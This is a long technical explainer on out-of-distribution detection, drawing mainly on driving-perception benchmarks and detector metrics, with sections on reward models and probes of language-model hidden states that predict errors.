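# What out-of-distribution detection in driving perception teaches about detecting novel prompts

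## Background: how a system flags an unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means trying to notice, while a trained model is running, when an input does not resemble the data the model learned from. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) traces the name to 2017 and the idea of letting a classifier decline to answer to older work on rejection. Its standard example is a car that should alert the driver and hand over control when it meets something absent from its training. More recently, researchers have tried the same idea on language models and on the networks that grade them.

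A network can receive an input that its training did not cover. For example, a self-driving car may encounter a mattress that has fallen off a van into its lane. The car's camera records the mattress, but the network that interprets the image learned to recognize only a short list of things found on streets, and mattresses are not on it. Similarly, a developer may ask a reward model, a network that scores how well a response answers a prompt, to grade a summary written in French when all the summaries it learned to grade were in English.

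US traffic reports quoted in *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) attribute about 150 deaths a year to lost cargo. In August 2026, Lambert (2026), in *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping*, relayed an owner's account of Tesla's driver-assistance software running over a log at 32 mph, though such an incident does not by itself show whether the software missed the log or detected it and drove on. In a controlled test of a reward model, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, machine-translated an open model's English test material into French, Spanish and German. The model picked the summary that people had preferred 72.3% of the time on the English originals and 64.4% of the time when both prompts and summaries were translated; chance is 50%.

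### The two networks

The car's network performs semantic segmentation, which means it assigns a class to every pixel. It computes a probability for each class on a fixed list and picks the most probable one. Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images, has 19 predefined classes, so a network trained on it must assign each pixel of a mattress to one of those 19. If it picks "road", the software that plans the car's path receives a map that shows clear road where the mattress is. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) describes this as the basic limitation of such networks, which often give wrong answers with high confidence for objects outside their list.

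The reward model is part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. The reward model learns from these choices to give each prompt and response a single score, with higher scores for the kinds of responses people prefer. Its confidence in a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it is 73% confident in the higher-scoring response whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that earn high scores. The reward model therefore scores a lot of text that no person has read.

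### Why a network answers anyway

A classifier first computes a raw number, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits f into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the input, so the network can't assign any probability to "none of these" unless someone builds that option in. The exponential also turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give the leading class 94%, and doubling all three raises that to 99.7%. A network is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made at 80% confidence are correct. A network that is well calibrated on familiar inputs may still be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones.

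Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, a ReLU network's confidence in one class approaches 100%. ReLU units, which are very common, pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. A network built from them divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Because there are only finitely many regions, an input that keeps being scaled up eventually enters one that it never leaves. The gap between the largest logit and the others then keeps growing, and the softmax pushes the leading class towards 100%. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, which is a mild condition.

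The theorem does not strictly cover photographs, because pixel values are bounded, but the same paper includes experiments on them. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, averaged 95% confidence on CIFAR-10 test pictures and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

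Changing the network's architecture can partly fix overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that provably comes to dominate the original ones as inputs move far from the training data. This guarantee is for very distant inputs, so it may not help with a mattress on asphalt, which consists of fairly ordinary colours and edges. To flag cases like that, the system needs some signal besides its answer.

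### The four parts of a detector

OOD detectors differ a great deal in their details, but they share four parts: reference data, a score, a threshold and a response.

Whether an input counts as familiar depends on the reference data. An input from the same distribution as those data is in-distribution (ID), and an input from a different one is OOD. The reference might be the Cityscapes images for the car and the English summaries for the reward model. The right choice is not always obvious. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the conditions a vehicle was designed for from the part of those conditions its model has learned. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the design conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within them, but the training data may have included too few pictures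 of it for the model to learn it. A detector that uses the design conditions as its reference will pass the rare sign, while one that uses the model's training data may flag it.

The system then computes an OOD score, a number that should be higher the less familiar the input is. The simplest score, from Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper, is the network's own top probability, reversed so that low confidence gives a high score. In segmentation, every pixel gets its own score, which produces a map the size of the image. Some detectors use the model itself and need little extra computation, but their quality then depends on the model's. Others add a separate algorithm around the model. LeVine and colleagues used only the reward model's numerical outputs, partly because developers do not always release their reward models' training data, and without it there is no way to measure how far a new summary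 is from those the model was trained on.

The system treats an input as unfamiliar when its score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms, so setting it means deciding whether missed inputs or false alarms matter more.

A system can respond to a flagged input by abstaining, which means declining to act on a prediction or to output it. It can refuse, defer to a person or switch to a fallback. For autonomous vehicles, Hodge and colleagues list a call to a human operator and a safe fallback mode with reduced performance. For the French summary, a developer could discard the score or find someone who reads French. A runtime monitor is a component that checks a model's predictions during use and rejects those it classifies as unsafe. A silent failure is a model error that no monitor flags, such as labelling the mattress "road" at 97%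 confidence when its score is below the threshold.

### Kinds of unfamiliarity

The literature sorts unfamiliar inputs by what has changed. Under semantic shift, the input is a new kind of thing, such as an object class the model never learned. Under covariate shift, the kind of thing is familiar but the conditions are new. In the driving example from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a system that never learned to recognize bicycles needs a detector for semantic shift, while a system that now has to work at night needs one for covariate shift. The two shifts can occur separately or together, as when an unfamiliar object such as a mattress appears in fog. If x is the input and y is its label, covariate shift changes the distribution p(x) but not p(y|x), while semantic shift changes the set of labels that can occur.

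Most OOD research concerns semantic shift, on the grounds that a good model should cope with fog, but no model can correctly name a class missing from its list. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where it may be right to reject anything that departs from the training data at all. They also define OOD inputs more broadly, as those to which a model cannot generalise or is not meant to, so where the boundary lies is partly a design decision.

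Terminology also varies. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) lists anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection as closely related problems. Shoeb and colleagues reserve "anomaly" for unusual members of a known class, such as a strange-looking vehicle, and "OOD" for classes the model never learned.

The French summary looks like covariate shift, since the task is the same but the language is different. Otherwise, the distinction between covariate and semantic shift fits language poorly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function from text to text, which has no list of classes for a prompt to fall outside. A reward model comparing two responses does have labels, but only two ("this one is better" and "that one is better"). No new prompt adds a third, so under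 the strict definition the model never encounters semantic shift. In language work the term needs a looser meaning, such as a topic or type of task that the training data lacked.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can be near-OOD, meaning slightly unlike the training data, or far-OOD, meaning very unlike it. To get a graded scale, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words in English text at increasing rates. Translating the text into French affected the reward model about as much as corrupting 15% of the words, so French was near-OOD for this network. They guess that the network's earlier, general training included many languages. The reward model still got most of the translated comparisons right, which shows that an unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong output.

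### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores eight inputs. Five are familiar and get 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Three are unfamiliar and get 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The detector mostly ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, but the familiar input at 0.7 scores higher than the unfamiliar inputs at 0.5 and 0.6.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs falsely flagged, at every possible threshold. With five familiar inputs and three unfamiliar ones, there are 15 pairs to compare. The unfamiliar inputs at 0.5 and 0.6 each score higher than four familiar inputs and lower than the one at 0.7, and the unfamiliar input at 0.9 scores higher than all five. The unfamiliar input therefore scores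 higher in 13 of the 15 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs falsely flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Catching 95% of only three unfamiliar inputs means catching all three, so the threshold must be just below 0.5. The familiar input at 0.7 is then falsely flagged, which makes the false-alarm rate one in five, or 20%. Hodge and colleagues want safety requirements written as a false-alarm rate at a stated catch rate, rather than as a request for "a robust OOD detector".

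AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are unfamiliar, against recall, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags. As the threshold falls, the detector flags the first unfamiliar input at 0.9, with a precision of 1. To reach the second, at 0.6, it must also flag the familiar input at 0.7, so precision drops to 2/3. Flagging the third, at 0.5, raises precision to 3/4. The average of these three precisions, a usual approximation of the area, is 0.81. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 3/8, the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in the list.

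AUPRC is useful when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If each familiar input is replaced with a hundred copies, there are 500 familiar inputs and still three unfamiliar ones. AUROC stays at 0.87 and FPR95 at 20%. But the threshold that catches all three unfamiliar inputs now produces 103 alarms, 100 of them false, and AUPRC drops to 0.35. Unfamiliar pixels are also rare in road images, because a piece of debris covers very little of the image. This is why Shoeb and colleagues prefer AUPRC to AUROC for segmentation.

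All three measures depend only on how the detector ranks inputs, so a badly overconfident network can still yield a useful score. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test, the digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on noise, but its confidence still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually got even higher confidence. Near-OOD text was much harder to detect. The confidence of a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* separated words in tweets from words in the newspaper with an AUROC of 80%, but the AUROC was only 61% for words in blogs, which are closer in style to a newspaper.

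Papers disagree about which class to call "positive", and this changes what the numbers mean. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat familiar inputs as positive. When they report cutting the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%, they mean the share of unfamiliar images that slip through while the detector accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Those are missed alarms, not false ones. The toy list gives quite different results under the two conventions:

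| Measure | Unfamiliar (OOD) is positive | Familiar (ID) is positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| FPR95 | 20% (familiar inputs flagged) | 67% (unfamiliar inputs missed) |

From here on, OOD is the positive class, so a false positive is a familiar input flagged as OOD. FPR95 follows this convention unless otherwise noted.

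## Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers are different things

A detector with a high AUROC is good at finding unfamiliar inputs, but developers usually care more about whether the model's output is wrong. There are really three questions here, and people often treat them as one:

- Does the input produce unusual values inside the network?
- Does the input come from a different distribution than the training data?
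- Will the model get the input wrong?

The mattress in the road comes from outside the training distribution and the network is bound to mislabel it, yet the values inside the network may look ordinary. The training data are full of cars, but the network may still label a parked car in deep shadow "road". Most detectors measure what happens inside the network, and most papers test them on whether they can tell that an input came from a different dataset, but safety depends on whether the output is wrong.

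### Why a network's internals may not reveal an unfamiliar input

Training a network only on familiar data does not push it to learn what sets unfamiliar inputs apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) conclude from this, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that the usual scores contain errors that no better formula can remove.

They divide the scores into two families. Logit-based scores, such as the top probability, measure how unsure the network is about which of its known classes to choose. Feature-based scores use the features, which are the numbers in the last layer before the logits. The best-known one is the Mahalanobis distance:

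d(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the input's features, μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and Σ describes how the features vary within classes. The distance is large when the input is far from every class average. It gives more weight to differences in directions where the training data vary little.

Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then showed it dogs. The network told its three classes apart with 95% accuracy, which it could do without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Logit-based scores failed in a similar test, where a network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently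 as it labelled real trucks.

To estimate how much of this is unfixable, the same team trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They call it an oracle because a real detector has no access to the unfamiliar ones. They count whatever the oracle still confuses as irreducible. With the largest model they tested, which had learned from internet-scale image data, this was still over 5% when the unfamiliar images came from classes close to the familiar ones. The 5% is only an estimate of the limit, since a more flexible classifier might do somewhat better.

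Much of the remaining error comes from not knowing which features to look at. For four models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

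A network can also be unsure how to label a familiar image. When a photograph contains several ImageNet objects, the network should be unsure, because more than one label is correct. Logit-based scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.6. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the top-probability score missed 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets.

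A detector that instead models the familiar data directly and flags anything improbable can go wrong. Li and colleagues show why with a one-dimensional example. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data flags inputs far from 0 on either side, although the unfamiliar ones are nearly all on the right. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks inputs from left to right and gets 0.92, the best possible here. A detector needs the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), and a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator, p(x).

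Other remedies have limits of their own:

- An ensemble, meaning several separately trained models, flags inputs on which its members disagree. With more familiar data the members agree more, even on things they have never seen.
- Outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about stand-in unfamiliar examples. It improved detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes under new conditions.
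- An extra "other" class works for things similar to its training examples. A network that learned keyboards, porcupines and "other", with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples, could place bottles and cans in "other" but not hamsters and mice.

How much this matters in practice varies a lot. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) compared detectors with a similar oracle in 19 settings. The oracle's AUROC was between 0.87 and 1.00, and no ordinary detector matched it. On four types of document held out of training, though, plain distance scores reached 0.85 to 0.94, which is high enough to be useful. On newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, every ordinary detector performed close to chance. The developer can't easily tell in advance which case applies, because finding out requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs.

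A detector can also score badly because the test is flawed. Balachandran first measured an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, for a detector meant to flag memos as unfamiliar. But the model had trained on memos, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the same detector scored 0.911.

### Familiar inputs that the model gets wrong

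Even a perfect OOD detector would leave some errors in place. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where Ω(x) is the true answer. An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope (OMS). An ideal runtime monitor would reject exactly the OMS inputs. An ideal OOD detector rejects everything outside the training distribution, whichever model is running. Two networks trained on the same data will generally make different mistakes, so they need different monitors, but the ideal OOD detector is the same for both.

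The two ideals conflict in two cases. An OOD detector throws away a good answer when the model handles an unfamiliar input correctly, and it lets an error through when the model gets a familiar input wrong. Guérin and colleagues show the first problem by brightening CIFAR-10 pictures in steps. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. There is no obvious step at which the pictures become OOD, and at every step the network is still right about many of them.

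In their main experiment, they paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones, making 27 pairs. Of each nine, three contained new classes, three contained familiar pictures that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. They ran two network architectures on every pair. Because they knew which pictures were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that always told familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones.

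For new classes, this perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. It caught a smaller share for altered pictures and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The 93% figure is flattering because it depends on unfamiliar inputs being common. On 1,000 familiar pictures, a network with 93.7% accuracy makes 63 errors. If the test also includes 1,000 pictures of new classes, which the network must get wrong, a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of the 1,063 errors, or 94%. If it includes only 10, the detector catches 10 of 73 errors, or 14%. New kinds of object are rare on most roads, most of the time, so the second mix is probably closer to what a car encounters.

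Which monitor looks best also depends on whether the task is to detect unfamiliar inputs or errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on both tasks. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training data and rejects anything outside them, clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead on unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers left out the training pictures that the network had misclassified, its average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in false alarms.

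*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports a similar split. Popular OOD methods were best at catching failures only when the unfamiliar images were very unlike the training data. When familiar things appeared under new conditions, simple scores based on softmax probabilities widely outperformed them. Success also means something different in the two tasks. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) points out that a new-class detector should accept every familiar object in altered conditions, while a failure detector should accept only those that the model classifies correctly.

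Guérin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of house numbers, which are small pictures with one label each, not road scenes. The logical point carries over to any model that makes mistakes on familiar inputs, but the percentages do not.

### Runway detection

Aviation researchers have since applied the distinction to a more realistic task. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in pictures taken during landing, and added three monitors. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the planned operating conditions. The OOD monitor uses nothing from the network and compares four simple properties of the picture, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training pictures. The OMS monitor compares values inside the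 network with those from correct detections.

They assign every monitor that uses the network's internal values to the OMS group, including many that other papers call OOD detectors. They do this because an odd internal value could come from an odd picture or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and the monitor can't distinguish between these cases.

On 2,212 simulated test pictures of runways that were not in the training data, the network was wrong 20.2% of the time. The monitors gave these results:

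| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all pictures) | Correct outputs rejected (% of all pictures) | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Rejecting pictures at random would give about 20%, so the OOD monitor was hardly better than chance at finding errors. Dario and colleagues take the combined result as evidence that the monitors complement one another. They may be right, but random rejections would add up in much the same way. All three monitors together still missed errors on 10.5% of pictures.

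The ranking reversed on corrupted pictures. Under the mildest level of random noise, the network was wrong on 31.9% of pictures. The OOD monitor rejected nearly everything, which removed all the errors along with the 67.9% of pictures that the network had handled correctly. The OMS monitor caught errors on only 3.9% of pictures and missed errors on another 28%, because it relies on the network's internal values, which the noise also disturbs. It makes sense to judge monitors by the errors they catch, as Guérin and colleagues propose, but a separate check on the input can still be useful.

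*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" in a second sense, for inputs that fail to activate the internal features a network needs for its task. Its monitor checks 34 such features and reaches an AUROC of 0.96 at telling pictures containing a runway from crops that leave out all four runway corners, which is much easier than predicting errors in general. Half of the normal test pictures had an average corner-position error above 1.9 pixels, and Valentin and colleagues note that errors over two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres. A monitor that confirms there is a runway in view will pass most pictures with errors that large.

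### Language models have no class list

Road benchmarks can define "unknown" as any object outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. Some language tasks also have a fixed list of classes. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, logit-based scores failed to flag at least 95% of pairs built from image captions. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would do as well. But the caption pairs have the same three labels, so BART could still answer correctly on an unfamiliar pair that the detector missed.

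A general-purpose language model has no such list. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read both images and text, argues that these models' concepts are open-ended and have no sharp boundaries, so definitions of OOD based on categories no longer work. The training distribution doesn't help much either, because it includes a large part of the public internet and developers often don't disclose what else is in it. An outsider usually can't check whether the training data contains a near-copy of a strange prompt.

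Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) got around this problem in *At the Edge of Understanding* by training a small model themselves. They trained it only on clean, machine-written children's stories, so they could be confident that a misspelled word was new to it. With commercial models, they could only add typos and measure the effect. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, typos in 5% of the words in each question lowered the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model, from 91.3% to 86.5%. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, dropped from 66.7% to 51.0%. The effect was similar but somewhat weaker on a version of the exam meant to exclude questions the models had memorised.

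The typos clearly caused errors, but their presence was a poor predictor of which answers were wrong. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar and a perfect detector rejects exactly those, the reported accuracies determine what share of the errors it catches. Rejecting half of the inputs at random would catch 50%.

| Model and unfamiliar input | Accuracy on familiar inputs | Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs | Errors caught |
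|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, new classes | 93.7% | 0% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, third brightness level | 93.7% | 55.2% | 88% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano, typos | 91.3% | 86.5% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, typos | 66.7% | 51.0% | 60% |
| Reward model, French translations | 72.3% | 64.4% | 56% |

New classes are the most favourable case for OOD detection, because the model is always wrong about them. Language has no exact equivalent. In the third row, 86% of the perfect detector's rejections would discard a correct answer. These shifts are mild, and the detector would look better on harsher ones. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that language models can get abruptly worse on another language or on highly specialised jargon.

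Model scope is also harder to define for language, because the definition needs a true answer Ω(x), and a request for a poem or career advice does not have one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, defines the distribution behind a language benchmark as covering prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. On that view, the same prompt and response can move from inside a model's scope to outside it because a different person grades them. Model scope works best for tasks with an agreed check, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests.

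### Does distribution still matter for narrow components?

One could therefore train a small classifier, or probe, to predict errors directly from a language model's hidden states, the values it computes as it processes text, instead of trying to detect unfamiliar inputs. This works to some extent. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found, on 444 programming tasks, that the hidden state at the end of a prompt carries information about whether the code the model then writes will pass its tests. Prompt length alone also predicts this better than chance. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states early in the reasoning add little across questions once the difficulty of each question is known, although they still help to separate two answers to the same question. Such probes may largely be recognizing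 hard questions, which would be good enough for deciding when to abstain as long as hard questions look the same after deployment.

Probes that predict a model's errors often do not transfer to new kinds of input. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two language models whether given programs were correct, then tried to predict which verdicts were right. For one model, the best probe beat the model's own stated probability by 0.11 AUROC on familiar data and by 0.09 when the programming language changed. For the other model, no method stood out. No predictor transferred reliably between a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles and one of practical tasks using software libraries. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes similar trouble with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. A probe that predicts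 errors is itself a narrow model with a limited training set, so it too can receive inputs outside its training distribution.

The best reason to reserve OOD detection for components such as reward models is that "unlike the training data" has a fairly definite meaning for them, which it lacks for a chatbot as a whole. A reward model learns from a finite list of comparisons, and its developer can check that list and see, for example, that it contains no French. The text a reward model scores also keeps changing as the policy trains.

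The argument has limits, because a reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model and keeps abilities that its list of comparisons does not show, such as some grasp of French. The reward model in the table also picked the wrong summary in more than a quarter of the English comparisons, even though those inputs were familiar. An OOD flag is therefore a reason to check a reward model's score, and the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the score is right.

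## How driving systems find unknown objects on the road

Road scenes suit out-of-distribution (OOD) research because the Cityscapes class list defines which objects count as unknown, and a person can outline those objects by hand. Since 2016, researchers have built several datasets of these outlined images and tested dozens of scores on them. The best scores now detect nearly all the unknown pixels in a standard test with very few false alarms, but others that seem sensible in theory do hardly better than guessing.

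### The benchmarks

*From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) describes LostAndFound (2016) as the first dataset for small obstacles on the road. It contains 37 kinds of obstacle in 13 German street settings, filmed with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. Its labels cover only the obstacles and the road surface. The obstacles include children and bicycles, although Cityscapes also includes both. Later researchers therefore removed the images that show them, leaving a subset called LostAndFound-NoKnown with 1,043 test images and 1,709 objects.

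To prevent overfitting to the test objects, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) kept most of the test images in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* hidden and asked researchers to submit running programs. If the objects were public, someone could train a detector to tell Cityscapes from exactly those objects, and its high score would be a poor measure of how well it detects others. One part of the benchmark has 1,000 hidden street images with animals, sofas and other objects pasted in. A second part used new objects from the web every three months, though Zhao and colleagues found no updates after August 2022. The third has 275 real photographs from LostAndFound, with more complete labels. Because these objects were not pasted in, the photographs help to expose detectors that only recognize pasting.

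*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) is the most widely used benchmark today. Its anomaly track has 100 photographs from the web, with 26 types of unknown object anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle track has 327 images with 388 objects of 31 types, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, on the road ahead. Some of these scenes are at night or in snow. Only the road area counts towards the score, and the labels are private.

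Obstacles cover just 0.12% of the pixels on the obstacle track, and clear road covers about 39%. A detector that scored pixels at random would therefore get an AUPRC of about 0.3%. (Road papers usually give AUPRC as a percentage.)

### Scoring pixels and scoring objects

Suppose a test set contains a tree trunk of 10,000 pixels and ten bottles of 100 pixels each. A detector that finds the trunk and misses every bottle catches 91% of the unknown pixels but only one of the 11 objects. Pixel-level measures such as AUPRC and FPR95 give large objects more weight, so Chan and colleagues added measures that count objects.

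They first apply a threshold to the score map, which leaves a set of flagged regions. For each true object k, they take the flagged regions that touch it, K̂(k), and compute an adjusted overlap:

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ K̂(k)| / |(k ∪ K̂(k)) \ A(k)|

Here A(k) is the set of pixels that belong to other true objects. When one flagged region covers two neighbouring boxes of equal size, adjusting for these pixels raises its overlap with each box from 0.5 to nearly 1. This makes sense for driving, because the car has to detect that something is there, and whether it is one box or two matters little.

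An object counts as found if its sIoU is above some cut-off τ. A flagged region counts as a false alarm if the share of it that lies on true objects is no higher than τ. The two kinds of error go into an F1 score:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP)

TP is the number of objects found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. A detector that finds eight of ten objects and raises four false alarms has an F1 score of 16/22, or 73%. The benchmark averages F1 over cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.75.

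### Softmax and logit scores

The simplest scores use the network's ordinary output. With logits f and softmax probabilities p, as before, the maximum-softmax and maximum-logit scores for a pixel are:

s = 1 − max_k p_k  and  s = −max_k f_k

The second is often better, because softmax probabilities drop when two known classes resemble each other. Take a pixel on a pickup truck with logits of 10 for "car", 9.5 for "truck" and 0 for "road", and a pixel on an unknown object with logits of 4, 1 and 0. The top softmax probability is 62% for the pickup and 94% for the unknown object, so the softmax score rates the pickup as less familiar. The maximum-logit scores are −10 and −4, which puts the two pixels in the right order. A related score, called the energy, uses all the logits:

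s = −log Σ_k exp(f_k)

It gives −10.5 for the pickup and −4.1 for the unknown object.

Raw logits do not always outperform softmax scores. Shoeb and colleagues compared the maximum logit with softmax entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, on the same network. The maximum logit had a higher AUPRC on LostAndFound-NoKnown (60.2% versus 36.9%), but both methods scored 42.7% on the obstacle track.

Zhao and colleagues point out that all these scores work without access to the network's parameters or training data, so a carmaker could use them on a perception system bought from a supplier. But if an unknown object produces a very high logit, no score computed from the outputs will reveal the mistake.

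### Dropout and ensembles

Like an ensemble, dropout looks for disagreement between several predictions for the same pixel, but it gets them from one network by switching off random units on each of T passes. If y_c^t is the probability of class c on pass t, and ȳ_c is the average over passes, the total uncertainty is the entropy of the average:

H = −Σ_c ȳ_c log ȳ_c

Subtracting the average entropy of the individual passes leaves the mutual information, which measures disagreement:

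I = H − (1/T) Σ_t (−Σ_c y_c^t log y_c^t)

Suppose two passes over a pixel both give "road" 50% and "sidewalk" 50%. The average is 50/50, so H is 0.69, and I is 0 because the passes agree. If one pass over another pixel gives "road" 100% and the other gives "sidewalk" 100%, H is still 0.69, but I is also 0.69. The first pixel may lie on a blurry kerb. For the second, the network's answer depends on which units are running, and more training data could reduce this kind of uncertainty.

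In the Fishyscapes tests, mutual information from dropout scored higher than maximum softmax, with an AUPRC of 9.8% against 1.8% on real photographs and 48.7% against 12.9% on pasted objects. The order reversed on the obstacle track, where Shoeb and colleagues list maximum softmax at 15.7%, dropout at 4.9% and an ensemble at 1.1%.

In Chan and colleagues' counts, the ensemble raised 3,758 false alarms at the most lenient cut-off on a track with 388 objects, compared with 1,494 for maximum softmax. It may have done so badly because its networks all learned from the same clear-weather German streets, so they disagree about snow or strange asphalt but agree that a small grey box is road. This matters beyond driving because ensembles are also often used to check reward models.

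### Density models

The Mahalanobis distance is a simple density model, which assumes that each class's features follow a bell curve. Blum and colleagues used something more flexible, a normalizing flow. This is a network g that reversibly turns a feature vector z into another vector η of the same length. Training pushes the η of familiar features towards a standard bell curve, whose density is easy to compute. The density of z is then:

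log p(z) = log p(η) + log |det(dg/dz)|

The last term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around z. The OOD score is −log p(z).

An input can have a high density without being typical. Shoeb and colleagues note that image models trained on one dataset have repeatedly assigned higher likelihoods to pictures from another. Part of the reason is geometric. In a standard bell curve with 1,000 dimensions, nearly every sample lies about 32 units from the centre (the square root of 1,000), because a thousand small deviations add up. Yet the density is highest at the centre, where its logarithm is about 500 higher than at a typical sample. A detector that relied on density would rate the centre as the most familiar input, although nothing in the training data looks like it. For pictures, the equivalent could be a very smooth, plain image.

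Detectors also make the opposite error. Blum and colleagues' flow got an AUPRC of 61.7% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, which resembles Cityscapes, but 0.8% on the obstacle track, where it raised almost 11,000 false alarms. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the variety of road surfaces. The flow was right in a sense, because those surfaces were unlike its training data. But the difference was covariate shift, and the benchmark rewards only detecting objects.

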